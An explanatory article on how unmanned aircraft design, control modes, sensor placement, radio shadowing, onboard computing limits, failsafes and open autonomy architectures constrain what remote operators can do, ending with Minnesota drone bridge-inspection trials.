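# How unmanned aircraft design and onboard software limit operator control over missions

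## How a remote operator controls an unmanned aircraft

An unmanned aircraft is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Unmanned aircraft range from multirotor drones weighing a few pounds to the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a ground-surveillance jet that flies above 50,000 feet. According to the FAA, the US civil aviation regulator, an unmanned aircraft system consists of the aircraft, the control station and the data link between them. The person responsible for the aircraft in flight is called the operator, or the remote pilot when discussing piloting.

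The operator of an unmanned aircraft learns about the flight only through sensor data sent over a data link, and can act only by sending commands over that link to an onboard computer. Engineers decide long before take-off what the sensors can show and which commands the computer will accept, and these decisions limit what the operator can do with a mission.

### From the hand to the control surface

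An operator commands the aircraft from a ground control station, a set of screens, controls and computers. A typical station has two consoles, one for flying and one for the payload (the cameras, radar or other mission equipment), according to a Northrop Grumman director in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Ground control stations* (2010). To turn the aircraft left around a storm, for example, the operator moves a stick or clicks on a map. The station turns that input into a digital message, and a radio or satellite transmitter sends it to the aircraft over the data link.

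The onboard flight computer receives the message, which usually specifies a target, such as banking 15 degrees left or flying due west, rather than a movement of the controls. The computer reads its gyroscopes and accelerometers, which measure rotation and acceleration, and compares the aircraft's motion with the target. It then signals the actuators, the motors or hydraulic rams that move the control surfaces, and keeps correcting for wind and turbulence without further orders. A multirotor has no such surfaces, so its computer speeds up some motors and slows others. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What is an uncrewed aircraft and how does it actually fly* cites these constant small corrections as one reason an aircraft can fly steadily while its operator does nothing.

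Williams (2007), in *An Assessment of Pilot Control Interfaces for Unmanned Aircraft*, a study for the FAA, describes the steps that link an aircraft's ailerons (the hinged surfaces that roll the wing) to its position. Moving the ailerons produces roll acceleration, which builds up into a roll rate and then a bank angle. The bank angle sets the rate of turn, which changes the heading, and heading combined with speed and wind determines how the aircraft's position changes. Most of these steps are integrations over time, and either the operator or the software has to perform each one by judging how long to hold an input and when to remove it. An operator can enter the chain at any of six points to control horizontal position, and there are five such points for height and three for timing. The software handles the steps before the point where the operator enters.

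### From the camera to the screen

A camera on the aircraft records a scene, a processor prepares the video for transmission, the data link carries it down, and the station displays it to the operator. Each stage loses some information. The camera captures only its field of view, the angle it can see at one moment. A movable camera also has a field of regard, which is all the directions it can point in without part of the aircraft blocking it. The link's bandwidth limits the sharpness and frame rate of the video the operator receives.

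Howe (2017), in *The Leading Human Factors Deficiencies in Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, drew on 2,300 hours of flying unmanned aircraft to list other sensory cues that remote operators lack. A single camera gives no depth perception, and the operator feels no vibration or g-force and hears no change in the engine. The camera also has advantages, since it can zoom, capture infrared and overlay map data on the image, but zooming in cuts the surroundings out of view.

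The picture also reaches the operator late. Latency is the delay between an event and its display, or between a command and its effect. Howe attributes it to processing, the signal path and the speed of the servos that move the control surfaces. A long delay can cause pilot-induced oscillation, in which the operator corrects, sees no result and corrects again, and the combined corrections make the aircraft overshoot.

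An aircraft may not need this video to stay in the air. The flight computer uses gyroscopes and satellite navigation, while the mission camera is generally for people to watch. The aircraft can therefore hold its course when the operator's screen is blank, and the flight computer can have no data about a hazard that is obvious on the screen.

### Control modes

A control mode is the level at which the operator commands. Three are in common use.

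| Control mode | What the operator sets | What the software does | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stick and throttle | Usually bank angle, rate of climb and engine power | Moves the surfaces and keeps the aircraft stable | Direct control of roll and pitch rates |
| Autopilot settings | Heading, height, airspeed | Also chooses the bank, climb and power needed to reach them | The choice of how steeply to climb or turn |
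| Waypoints | Points on a map, with heights and sometimes times | Also steers from point to point | Quick departures from the route |

Williams inventoried 15 unmanned aircraft systems and found only two, the Hunter and the Pioneer, that let anyone move the control surfaces directly. On those two, only a pilot standing outside with the aircraft in sight did so, for take-off and landing. All 15 systems could fly by waypoints.

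Each higher level of control saves the operator work but removes options. An operator who commands vertical speed can choose how fast to climb but has to watch the altimeter and level off at the right moment. An operator who enters a target altitude does not have to monitor the climb but cannot choose its rate. Waypoints save the most work, but they are poorly suited to an unexpected order from air traffic control or a sudden encounter with other traffic, because the operator has to edit the route to make a turn. Williams therefore expected that aircraft in shared airspace would need a lower level of control than waypoints.

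One control mode can also override another. An undated slide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes an "auto flight" program, loaded before launch, that needs no commands if the mission goes as planned. "Directed flight" commands such as a new heading, "hold" or "return to base" override that program. In "manual flight", a person with stick and throttle or an autopilot on the ground controls the aircraft.

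Having several control modes can confuse the operator. On the Predator, pushing the stick forward or back normally commands a rate of climb, but with the airspeed hold on, the same push commands airspeed. Since the aircraft changes speed partly by raising or lowering its nose, the attitude display can look much the same in both cases. An operator who has lost track of the mode may think the aircraft is climbing in response to a command that was actually for a different speed. Williams proposed an interface without separate modes to solve this problem.

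### The MQ-9 and the Global Hawk

The pilot of an MQ-9 Reaper, an armed aircraft, uses a joystick and throttle and has a view from a forward camera. "You do actually fly it," a US Air Force pilot told Aviation Today (2017), contrasting it with the Global Hawk. The Global Hawk's operator uses a keyboard and mouse. "The airplane flies itself," a major says in the US Air Force's *Pilots make long commute to Global Hawk University*. "We direct it and tell it where to go."

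Williams concluded that the level of a command matters more than the device used to enter it, and a comparison of the Predator B and Global Hawk supports this, although pilots do complain about typing flight commands into text boxes. A computer moves the control surfaces on both aircraft. The Predator B's stick commands bank angle and rate of climb, and in Williams's inventory the Global Hawk's on-screen controls offered the equivalent of both, plus a heading setting that the Predator B lacked. But a Predator B pilot could set engine thrust directly, while a Global Hawk pilot could only set an airspeed. The Predator B pilot also flew by the camera view, as if sitting in the nose, while the Global Hawk pilot flew by a moving map, as if watching from outside. The inventory is old, and Northrop Grumman has since rebuilt the Global Hawk's station with new displays and software. The new station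 first flew an aircraft in 2020, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *First Flight Performed with New Global Hawk UAV Ground Station* (2020).

Newer designs have no control stick. Cushman (2025) reports in *Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA makes first flight* that the operator of the YFQ-44A, a US combat prototype, launched it by pressing a button, then supervised while it flew its path and landed. Anduril, the manufacturer, did not design it for remote piloting. Civil rules in the United States may also move away from manual control. Part 108, a proposed regulation for drones flying beyond the operator's sight, would put a "flight coordinator" in charge of one or more aircraft and limit their access to the controls through "simplified user interaction", as Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* summarises it. The final rule was still under federal review in early December 2026, according to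 Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

### When the software acts without a command

The data link will fail at some point. When it does, the aircraft enters a state called lost link and follows stored instructions, which may be to carry on, circle at a set place, return or land. Cantwell (2021), a general who flew the RQ-4D, NATO's version of the Global Hawk, explains in *Piloting Unmanned Aircraft with a Computer Mouse* that an aircraft instructed to circle for three hours with fuel for two will circle until it crashes. The operator therefore controls a lost-link flight only through the instructions stored beforehand, which Cantwell tells pilots to keep updating. The FAA uses a separate term, flyaway, for an aircraft that the pilot cannot control and that is not behaving in a predictable or planned way.

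A failsafe is an action the software takes by itself when it detects a fault. The RQ-4D, for example, lands automatically, but it breaks off the landing and climbs away if its computer detects a fuel imbalance, a poor approach angle or a doubtful navigation solution.

An override is a command that replaces what the software is doing or is about to do. For example, when an RQ-4D meets icing while descending, the pilot switches off its automatic climb, because climbing would take the aircraft back into the ice.

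Flight envelope protection is software that keeps speed, attitude and load within set limits. On an aircraft whose stick commands bank angle, an operator who holds the stick all the way to one side gets the maximum bank the software allows.

A geofence is a boundary stored in software that triggers a warning, blocks a command or starts an automatic manoeuvre. If a small drone has an airport on its stored map, its software may prevent the motors from starting beside the runway. The RQ-4D, a much larger and more expensive aircraft, could not automatically recognise national borders when Cantwell wrote.

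Flight termination ends the flight at once, usually by destroying the aircraft or making it fall. The FAA's definition covers cases where the lost link can't be recovered, the aircraft is out of control, or another failure makes the flight unsafe. A test crew might cut the engine of an aircraft that no longer obeys steering commands and is heading for a town.

### Where control can fail

When an operator cannot get an aircraft to do what a mission needs, the operator cannot see what matters, there is no command for what the operator wants, or the aircraft does not carry out the command in time.

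Cantwell's description of flying an RQ-4D along a border shows why all three need asking. A moving map shows the pilot where the aircraft is. A command for turning away exists, and a few mouse clicks are enough to give it. Time is the difficulty. The aircraft flies at 350 knots and banks less than 20 degrees, and Cantwell says its turns often need a radius of more than five miles. The textbook formula for a level turn agrees. The radius is the speed squared divided by the product of gravitational acceleration and the tangent of the bank angle,

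r = v² / (g tan φ),

which at 350 knots (180 metres per second) and 20 degrees comes to about 9 kilometres, or 5.6 miles. A quarter turn at that radius takes some 80 seconds.

If the main link drops, the aircraft can switch to a backup link, but switching takes time. Until a backup connects, the aircraft continues on the pilot's last instruction, covering 180 metres every second. Cantwell's solution is to shut off the backup links, which gives the pilot more control over the outcome because losing the main link then sends the aircraft straight into its lost-link plan. Near a border, that plan is to turn away immediately.

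Complaints about restrictive onboard computing can refer to two different problems. The processor may be too slow, so that video and commands lag or the aircraft cannot run a function such as obstacle detection at a useful speed. Or the software may refuse or replace commands, as envelope protection and geofences do. A faster processor shortens the lag, but only an override or a code change lets the operator exceed a bank limit. Some gaps have neither cause. Cantwell attributes the RQ-4D's lack of border awareness to cost, since each added sensor or automatic input costs millions of dollars to build and certify as airworthy.

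These limits affect whether an aircraft stays under meaningful human control, a demand often made of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. People must be able to understand, direct and answer for what a system does, though theorists differ on what that takes. Limits on the operator can protect this control as well as hinder it. Williams cites experiments from the 1970s, on manned and unmanned aircraft, in which pilots whose controls commanded bank angle and vertical speed flew more precisely than pilots with conventional controls. They also made fewer procedural errors and had more attention to spare, even though they no longer directly commanded the control surfaces. Higher levels of automation can make the operator's work harder. In a 1991 airliner study that Williams also describes, crews had to change their flight plan partway through. Those in the more automated MD-88 took longer to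 do so and reported a heavier workload than crews in the older DC-9, who switched to flying by hand. Both sets of crews completed the flight safely.

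## Calculations of camera view, radio cover and computing delay

Lengths, angles and speeds that designers set before the first flight determine much of what an operator can see and command. School trigonometry is enough to estimate most of these limits. The estimates assume flat ground, still air and aircraft parts with straight edges, so they only approximate the limits of a particular aircraft.

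### Ground covered by a camera

A camera looking straight down from height h covers a width of ground

w = 2h tan(FOV/2),

where FOV is the field of view. At 3,000 metres, a 30-degree view covers about 1,600 metres and a 2-degree view about 105 metres.

If the picture is 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel in the 30-degree view spans 84 centimetres of ground, so a person is less than one pixel across. In the 2-degree view, a pixel spans 5.5 centimetres and the same person is about nine pixels across, but the picture covers only about 1/235 as much ground. A car travelling at 50 km/h from the middle of this narrower view leaves the frame in under four seconds unless the camera follows it. The operator then has to zoom out to find the car again, and in the wide view it measures only about five pixels by two.

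More pixels would ease this trade-off, but covering the whole 1,600 metres at 5.5 centimetres per pixel takes an image of about 490 million pixels, compared with 2 million for ordinary high-definition video. The data link has to carry that image, or the aircraft has to discard most of it.

When the camera looks sideways at 30 degrees below the horizon, the line of sight from an altitude of 3,000 metres is 6,000 metres long. The 2-degree view then covers a patch about 210 metres wide and 420 metres deep, in correspondingly less detail.

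Video can lose many frames before gaps appear in its coverage of the ground. *An Efficient Approach to Communication-aware Path Planning for Long-range Surveillance Missions* (2017), which plans routes for aircraft inspecting linear infrastructure, notes that successive video frames overlap heavily at normal speeds. An aircraft flying at 50 metres per second and recording 30 frames per second moves 1.7 metres between frames. If each frame covers a 105-metre square, successive frames share 98 per cent of their ground. If a weak link cuts the video to one frame every three seconds, the aircraft moves 150 metres between frames and the operator never sees 45 metres of every 150.

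The field of regard is a separate design choice. The patent *Unmanned aircraft turn and approach system* (Nicoloff, 2020) describes an aircraft whose camera pod turns only in yaw (left and right relative to the airframe). Such a pod can be lighter and simpler than one that also tilts, but the whole aircraft has to pitch or roll to point the camera higher or lower.

### Parts of the aircraft that block its sensors

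Most small drones carry the camera underneath, where the body blocks the view upwards. Take a camera 0.15 metres below a body whose edge is 0.30 metres away horizontally. The steepest line of sight that clears the edge rises at

arctan(0.15/0.30) ≈ 27 degrees.

A surface 5 metres above the camera comes into view only at a horizontal distance of 5/tan 27°, or about 10 metres. Any part of the surface nearer than that is hidden, which is a problem under a bridge, where the surface to be inspected is overhead. Hanging the camera 0.30 metres below the body raises the upward viewing limit from 27 to 45 degrees and halves the hidden distance, but the drone then needs longer legs to keep the camera off the ground.

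Those legs also block the camera's view. A leg 2 centimetres wide and 20 centimetres from the lens hides nearly 6 degrees of the scene, or 3 metres of a wall 30 metres away. With the camera zoomed to a 2-degree view, the leg can fill the whole picture.

Propellers come into the camera's view only in some manoeuvres. A multirotor flies forward by tilting its nose down, while a stabilised camera stays level. Suppose the edge of a front propeller is 0.10 metres above the lens and 0.25 metres ahead of it. In a hover, the edge is 22 degrees above the centre of the picture, just outside the camera's 40-degree vertical view, so an operator who checks the view then will not see it. When the drone tilts forward by 20 degrees to fly fast, the edge drops to 2 degrees above the centre and the blades sweep across the upper half of the picture.

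Added equipment obstructs obstacle sensors in the same way. A lamp mounted 0.10 metres to the side of a downward-facing sensor and extending 0.20 metres below it blocks the sensor's view beyond 27 degrees from vertical on that side. A range sensor may also measure the distance to the lamp, and the software can then prevent the aircraft from moving because it treats the lamp as an obstacle. An engineer can set the software to ignore that direction, but the aircraft then has no protection against real obstacles there.

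On fixed-wing aircraft, the wing is the main obstruction to the camera's view. *Autonomous Tracking and Terminal Guidance of Moving Targets for Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2026) describes an aircraft circling a target with a camera that pans and tilts. As the aircraft banks more steeply to hold the circle, the lowered wing blocks the camera's view of the target, even though the camera is still within its mechanical limits. The designers therefore added a limit on bank angle to the flight controller.

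A short derivation shows when this happens. For an aircraft at height h circling a target at radius R, the target lies arctan(h/R) below the horizon. If the camera is level with the wing, the wing blocks the target once the bank angle φ exceeds that angle, so a clear view needs tan φ < h/R. The patent application *Methods and Apparatus for Line-of-Sight Enforcement* (2025) gives the same critical angle. The turn formula from the RQ-4D example, rearranged, gives tan φ = v²/(gR). Putting the two together, the radius cancels and leaves

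h > v²/g.

To keep the target in view while circling, the aircraft has to stay above about 255 metres at 50 metres per second, and above about 1,020 metres at 100 metres per second. A wider circle doesn't help, because the target's angle below the horizon shrinks along with the bank angle. The operator can only climb, slow down or give up the steady circle. A 15-metre-per-second tailwind on one side of the circle raises the slower aircraft's minimum height to about 430 metres. Hanging the camera half a metre below a wing that extends 8 metres to each side gains less than 4 degrees of view.

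### Radio cover in a turn

The wing can also block a radio signal, and does so more easily, because ground stations are usually far away and therefore close to the horizon. For an aircraft 3 kilometres up and 60 kilometres away, the station lies arctan(3/60), or about 3 degrees, below the horizontal. The Earth's curvature adds a quarter of a degree. If the aircraft carries its antenna on the belly and banks 25 degrees towards the station, the station ends up 22 degrees above the plane of the wing, on the opposite side from the antenna.

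How often a banked turn blocks the belly antenna depends on the direction of travel. When an aircraft flying away from its station turns for home, left or right, the station is on the inside of the turn, on the side of the lowered wing. When an aircraft flying towards its station turns back before reaching it, the station is on the outside, under the raised wing. If the wings and fuselage are treated as one large flat plate, a half turn for home at 25 degrees of bank and 50 metres per second takes 34 seconds and blocks the antenna for about 32 of them, so the operator loses signal while the aircraft is carrying out an order to come back.

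NASA sponsored flights in 2013 that measured radio signal loss during turns by an S-3B Viking, a crewed jet. *Latest Results for L-Band/C-Band Air-Ground Channel Measurement and Modeling* (Matolak, Shalkhauser and Kerczewski, 2015) describes one turn over the California desert. The aircraft rolled to 26.9 degrees while about 21 kilometres from the ground station, at an elevation angle of about 5 degrees. At around 5 gigahertz, a band proposed for controlling unmanned aircraft, the signal weakened for 52 seconds. The average loss was 15 decibels, a factor of about 30, and the worst was 34 decibels, a factor of about 2,500. In open air, moving the aircraft 50 times further away would cause the same loss as the worst measured.

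For that turn, at the campaign's usual speed of 90 metres per second, the flat-plate calculation gives a blockage of about 50 seconds. This matches the measured blockage more closely than would be expected from such a crude model, since a real wing is narrow and the aircraft did not hold its steepest bank throughout. The team also tested a lower frequency, around 970 megahertz, at which the blockage lasted only 33 to 36 seconds.

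*Air-Ground Channel Characterization for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) draws on more than 200 cases from the same flights in which a wing or engine blocked the signal. The worst loss exceeded 35 decibels, and the longest case lasted 74 seconds. The loss depended on the aircraft's roll angle, but not on the terrain near the station or the distance to it. Deep losses lasted no longer than shallow ones. Whether the link drops depends on how much spare signal strength the designer allowed. A link with 20 decibels to spare would hold through the average loss in the desert turn but drop at the worst point.

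*A Survey of Air-to-Ground Propagation Channel Modeling for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) suggests that shadowing by the airframe could be minimal for small drones, which have no large wings, depending on frequency and antenna placement. In later measurements reported in *Towards Robust and Efficient Communications for Urban Air Mobility* (2023), however, one drone hovered while another flew a route around it, and the signal strength varied with the angle at which the hovering drone's frame came between them. About 4 per cent of the data packets had errors, mostly because the signal was too weak. *Air-to-Air Channel Characterization for UAV Communications at 3.4 GHz* (2026) found deep fades at particular heights and headings, and attributes them to the frame and to directions in which the antennas are weak. Batteries and motors cast a strong radio shadow because they conduct electricity.

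The usual remedy is a second antenna, but the antennas' positions matter more than their number. The Viking carried two receiving antennas for each band, nearly two metres apart but both on the belly, and at 5 gigahertz both lost more than 30 decibels in the desert turn. Matolak and colleagues recommend placing one antenna on top of the aircraft and one below, so that when a bank hides one, the other is exposed. They call this fix easy and effective, though according to the 2018 survey, separated antennas largely, but not always, cure the problem.

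Designers can also limit the bank angle, but with a distant ground station this makes turns much wider and slower. To keep the wing from blocking the radio link at 60 kilometres, the aircraft must bank less than 3 degrees. At 50 metres per second, this increases the turn radius from about 550 metres to 5 kilometres, and the half turn for home takes more than five minutes instead of 34 seconds.

A bank limit makes more sense for satellite links, because only certain bank angles cause trouble. The 2025 patent application gives the example of an aircraft at 22 degrees latitude using a satellite that stays above the equator. The satellite is about 26 degrees from the vertical, so banking 26 degrees towards it points the top of the aircraft at it. Many steerable antennas fail in that position because one of their two axes of rotation lines up with the satellite, and turning about that axis no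 longer changes where the antenna points, a problem called gimbal lock. The proposed software keeps a normal bank limit, 30 degrees in the example, while the satellite is well away from a cone around this direction, and lowers the limit smoothly as the satellite approaches the cone.

According to the application, the software "relaxes" path following and may fly a longer route than the one commanded, so the operator loses some precision. An aircraft told to turn tightly before a border might therefore turn wide to protect its link to the operator. Whether a wider turn is worse than several seconds without contact depends on the situation, but a fixed rule in the software settles the choice in advance.

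### Weight, power and heat

A faster onboard computer could process more pictures, but the aircraft would have to carry, power and cool it. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a computer module for small robots and drones, draws 7 to 25 watts. The much faster Jetson Thor, on sale since August 2025, draws 40 to 130 watts.

A 2-kilogram multirotor that hovers on 250 watts and has 100 watt-hours of usable battery can fly for 24 minutes. In an ideal hover, power rises with weight to the power of 1.5. Adding 0.3 kilograms of computer, mounting and heat sink therefore raises the hovering power to about 308 watts, and the computer itself uses 25 more. This cuts the flight time to 18 minutes. More than two thirds of the extra power is used to lift the added weight. A 130-watt computer would use about half as much power as the original drone needs to hover, before counting the computer's weight. On an aircraft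 the size of a Global Hawk, neither computer would make a noticeable difference.

Nearly all the electricity a processor uses becomes heat. If a heat sink warms by 2 degrees Celsius for each watt, a 25-watt processor runs 50 degrees above the surrounding air, or at 85 degrees on a 35-degree day. Processors commonly slow down when they get too hot. Air from the rotors helps cool the processor in flight, but not while the drone waits on hot tarmac, so its computer may be slowest just after take-off.

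Vision software can use up whatever computing power remains. In current families of object-detection networks, the smallest versions need roughly 6 billion operations to process a picture 640 pixels across, and the largest need roughly 200 billion. A processor that sustains 2 trillion useful operations per second can run the largest version on 10 pictures a second. Shrinking the 1,600-metre view to 640 pixels makes each pixel span 2.5 metres, so a car is less than two pixels long and the network is unlikely to detect it. Cutting a full high-definition picture into six tiles keeps the detail but takes six times the computation, which cuts the rate to fewer than two pictures a second.

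In 2000 *Uninhabited Air Vehicles*, a National Research Council study for the US Air Force, found that neither communications nor data processing limited military unmanned aircraft. It estimated that signal processors of the time needed 5 to 10 billion operations per second, and that 100 billion would be available within a few years. Those estimates were sound for the work the study considered, but running today's largest detectors at 30 pictures a second takes about 6 trillion operations per second, sixty times the capacity it expected.

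A designer can avoid the onboard limits by sending the video to a computer on the ground, where weight and cooling hardly matter. The aircraft then needs the data link to receive anything that computer finds. This may be acceptable for counting vehicles, but a drone that relies on that computer to detect power lines has no protection from them when the link drops.

### Delay as distance flown

An aircraft flying at v metres per second travels vt metres during a delay of t seconds before anything changes. If its camera takes f pictures per second, it travels v/f metres between pictures.

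| Delay | At 15 m/s (small multirotor) | At 50 m/s (propeller aircraft) | At 180 m/s (jet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/30 second, one frame at 30 per second | 0.5 m | 1.7 m | 6 m |
| 0.2 second, one frame at 5 per second | 3 m | 10 m | 36 m |
| 2 seconds | 30 m | 100 m | 360 m |
| 10 seconds | 150 m | 500 m | 1,800 m |

A detector that handles five pictures a second, one at a time, takes 0.2 seconds to process each. If a wire comes into view just after one picture is taken, the next picture is taken 0.2 seconds later, so the detector needs 0.4 seconds to find the wire. Requiring it to find an object in three pictures in a row reduces false alarms but adds another 0.4 seconds. At 15 metres per second, the drone flies 12 metres in those 0.8 seconds before it begins to brake.

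Braking takes room as well. With deceleration a, the distance needed to stop is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

For a drone that brakes at 5 metres per second squared and has a sensor range of 20 metres, the top safe speed is about 13.7 metres per second with a delay of 0.1 seconds and 10 metres per second with a delay of one second. So if the software caps the drone's speed while obstacle avoidance is on, a slow processor may be the reason an operator who pushes the stick fully forward gets only 10 metres per second. Cutting the delay to a tenth raises the top speed by only a little more than a third, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Doubling the sensor's range to 40 metres, with the one-second delay unchanged, raises the top speed to about 15.6 metres per second.

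When a pilot is in the loop, the delay includes the link delay in both directions and the pilot's decision time. Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control*, use a round-trip link delay of 0.2 to 10 seconds. Two aircraft flying head-on at 50 metres per second each get a kilometre closer in 10 seconds. An onboard computer that always waits for the pilot may therefore wait too long, but the pilot has no say in how the aircraft avoids the other one if the computer never waits.

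One method calculates beforehand how long an aircraft can safely wait for its pilot's command. It describes the situation with six numbers, including the distance between the two aircraft and the other aircraft's speed and heading. In each situation the computer can wait or manoeuvre, and a table gives the probabilities of what the other aircraft may do next. The result is a map of waiting times that the aircraft can look up in flight. If the pilot's command arrives in time but is out of date, the software looks for a safe manoeuvre of the same kind. For example, if the pilot ordered a turn, it looks for a safe turn rather than a climb.

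In 10,000 simulated encounters, the system used the pilot's commands 15.81 per cent more than an onboard avoidance system working alone, without causing a near mid-air collision. On average, it carried out the commands in the way the pilot preferred in 84 per cent of cases. The result depends on the simulated traffic, because the other aircraft's moves came from a preset table and real pilots may do things the table leaves out. Still, it suggests that a slow link does not always force a choice between safety and the pilot's authority. Simulator experiments are needed to measure how delay affects the pilot's own flying.

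### Closed interfaces and fixed commands

An aircraft with a clear view, a good link and a fast computer may still be unable to do a new job because its software doesn't support that job. For example, a gas sensor that a fire service wants to add to a drone needs a mounting point, power at the right voltage, a data format that the onboard computer can read and a place on the operator's screen. If the manufacturer keeps those details private, the fire service has to strap on a sensor with its own battery and radio, which adds weight and may block an obstacle sensor.

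Even then the operator can only read the gas level and fly by hand. The drone can follow rising gas levels towards a leak only if its software has a command for that, or an interface that lets another program steer. In 2000, the National Research Council distinguished "programmable" vehicles, which fly a stored mission and allow little redirection, from "responsive" vehicles, which an operator can easily redirect in flight. A responsive vehicle can still be unable to do new kinds of task, because the operator can redirect it only with the commands it already has.

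Simplified controls deliberately limit the commands available to the operator. *HADRON* (Casado Fauli, Malizia and colleagues, 2024) describes a Belgian military project to let soldiers with little training fly drones by tablet, voice or hand gestures. The planned gesture control offers only the main commands (take-off, landing and basic movements). Voice control adds waypoints and stored missions. A soldier who has to watch the surroundings as well as the drone may be better off with a short list of commands, as long as it includes the ones they need.

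The vision software is just as specific to its task. Casado Fauli and colleagues point out that engineers have to design it carefully for each use, and that different types of structural defect need different models. Software designed to find vehicles won't report a crack in a wall, even if the crack is clearly visible in the video.

Open architectures address the part of this problem caused by private interfaces. They publish how the parts of a system connect, so that another company can replace one part without redesigning the rest. The largest current example is the US Air Force's Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which the government owns. Its main use so far is on Collaborative Combat Aircraft such as the YFQ-44A, which are unmanned jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters.

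A-GRA divides the software into flight autonomy and mission autonomy, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* explains. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft stable and safe, and is closely tied to the airframe. Mission autonomy works out how to carry out the operator's instructions, such as an order to take off, and sends commands to the flight software through a standard interface. A company can therefore update tactics without changing the code that keeps the aircraft in the air.

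The Air Force buys the aircraft and their mission autonomy software separately, according to Colonel John Dayton, an Air Force official cited by Taylor (2025) in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*. By February 2026, Collins software was in flight tests on General Atomics' YFQ-42 and Shield AI software on Anduril's YFQ-44, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. Novelly (2026) reported in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* that the service gave both aircraft makers production contracts in June and that six other companies were competing to develop the autonomy software.

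The best evidence that the division works comes from a single flight in February 2026. The YFQ-44A flew under Shield AI's Hivemind, then switched in flight to Anduril's own Lattice and, according to Anduril, repeated the same test points. On a YFQ-42A flight, a ground operator sent commands through Collins's software for more than four hours, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*.

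According to that official page, software can move between aircraft in hours instead of months. A Shield AI executive told Air & Space Forces Magazine that fitting the company's software to a new type of aircraft takes weeks. These claims could both be true if the shorter time applies to swapping software on aircraft that engineers have already prepared. The difference hardly matters to an operator who discovers mid-mission that the aircraft lacks a function, because somebody still has to write and test the function first.

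In July 2026 the Air Force published A-GRA and a companion standard for sensors and other mission equipment, the Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture. "We can no longer afford to buy closed, proprietary platforms," an official says in the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*. The companion standard sets interfaces between hardware and software and absorbs the earlier Open Mission Systems standard, according to Smith (2026) in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*. In principle, a new sensor could then be added to the aircraft without the multiyear redesign that closed systems require.

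These standards give choices mainly to the buyer, who can hire a different company to add a task. The operator can use only the commands available in the installed mission software, and changing that software does not remove any limits in the flight software. Swapping software can also make the aircraft harder to predict. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit developing tactics for these aircraft, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the competing programs are not identical or equally capable. Jensen wants pilots to be able to query the software after each flight to learn why it acted as it did, a capability that was still in development.

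## Field trials of drones under bridges

Bridge inspectors need to see the underside of the deck, where it is hard to fly a small drone and point its camera. The Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT) encountered both problems in 2015, when it began trials with the consulting firm Collins Engineers. Minnesota has more than 20,000 bridges, and each needs an inspection at least every two years, according to MnDOT (2017). On large bridges, inspectors hang from ropes or stand in the bucket of a "snooper", a crane that reaches from the deck to the underside. Snoopers are expensive and require lane closures, so a drone could save money and keep people out of traffic.

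### The SkyRanger at four bridges

*Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Bridge Inspection Demonstration Project* (Zink and Lovelace, 2015) describes the first trial, in which the team flew an Aeryon SkyRanger. This five-pound multirotor cost about $140,000, flew for around 50 minutes on a battery and could work in the rain. Its camera could not point up, and the body above it blocked the view overhead. The team mounted a 360-degree video camera on top, but Wi-Fi interference kept it from working properly.

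The SkyRanger's software also prevented the team from flying the drone under a concrete deck. Concrete decks block GPS, and if the drone lost its GPS signal, it climbed straight up and flew back to its launch point.

At three of the bridges, the team checked whether the drone's images showed the condition of each part listed in the previous inspection report.

| Bridge | Parts listed | Visible, at least partly | Not visible |
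|---|---|---|---|
| Chisago County, 80-foot concrete beam bridge | 9 | 5 | 4, all because the drone could not fly under the deck |
| Oronoco, 296-foot concrete arch | 19 | 12 | 7, of which 4 because of FAA rules |
| Morrison County, five-span steel truss footbridge | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The drone did worst at the smallest bridge, in Chisago County. It showed the road surface, the railings and the outer faces of the girders, but not the abutments or the bearings that support the girders. The earlier report had recorded eight missing nuts at those bearings, and the drone could not show whether anyone had replaced them. The low clearance under this bridge would have made flying difficult even with a GPS signal.

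At Oronoco, a zoom lens partly solved the problem. From beside the bridge, it showed the floor beams, the columns and a concrete cap whose known cracks were only a quarter of a millimetre wide. It did not show the underside of the deck, where the earlier report had recorded scattered cracks. Four other gaps were unrelated to the aircraft. The FAA required the drone to stay below the top of the roadside barrier, so it could not photograph the road surface.

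The steel bridges suited the drone much better, probably because their open frameworks block less of a side camera's view. The fourth bridge, the Arcola railway bridge, stands 185 feet above the St. Croix River, and inspectors normally climb it on ropes. The drone gave clear views of hard-to-reach parts, and Zink and Lovelace call the bridge an ideal candidate for drone inspection where the rules do not require an inspection at arm's length.

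These results probably overstate how well an inspector would find new defects by drone, because at three bridges the team already knew what to look for. At Arcola the team had no previous report, but this meant it also had no list of known defects to check for any it had missed.

One site, the Chisago County bridge, was enough to show that the task was impossible with the SkyRanger's design. The trials cannot show how often the problem arises elsewhere, because the four bridges were not a representative sample. The team chose them for variety, safety, location, the cooperation of local agencies and FAA requirements. It had also planned to compare several drones, but the FAA did not approve the others in time. One of those, made by the Swiss company senseFly, could look straight up and fly under decks, so the SkyRanger's limits did not apply to all drones even in 2015.

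### Automatic return in open air and under a deck

Returning home is a common failsafe and a reasonable one in open air. A drone that depends on GPS to hold its position can drift with the wind when the signal fails. Climbing takes it away from people, trees and buildings, and often restores the signal because less of the sky is blocked. The launch point is usually a clear spot that the operator has already checked. The drone can do all this even if the operator is distracted or has lost the data link.

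Under a bridge, the deck blocks the signal and is also directly in the path of the climb. The SkyRanger's camera could not show the operator how close the deck was. A second failsafe stopped the motors if the drone struck something. This protects bystanders from the propellers, but a drone that hit the deck would then fall into the river or onto the road below.

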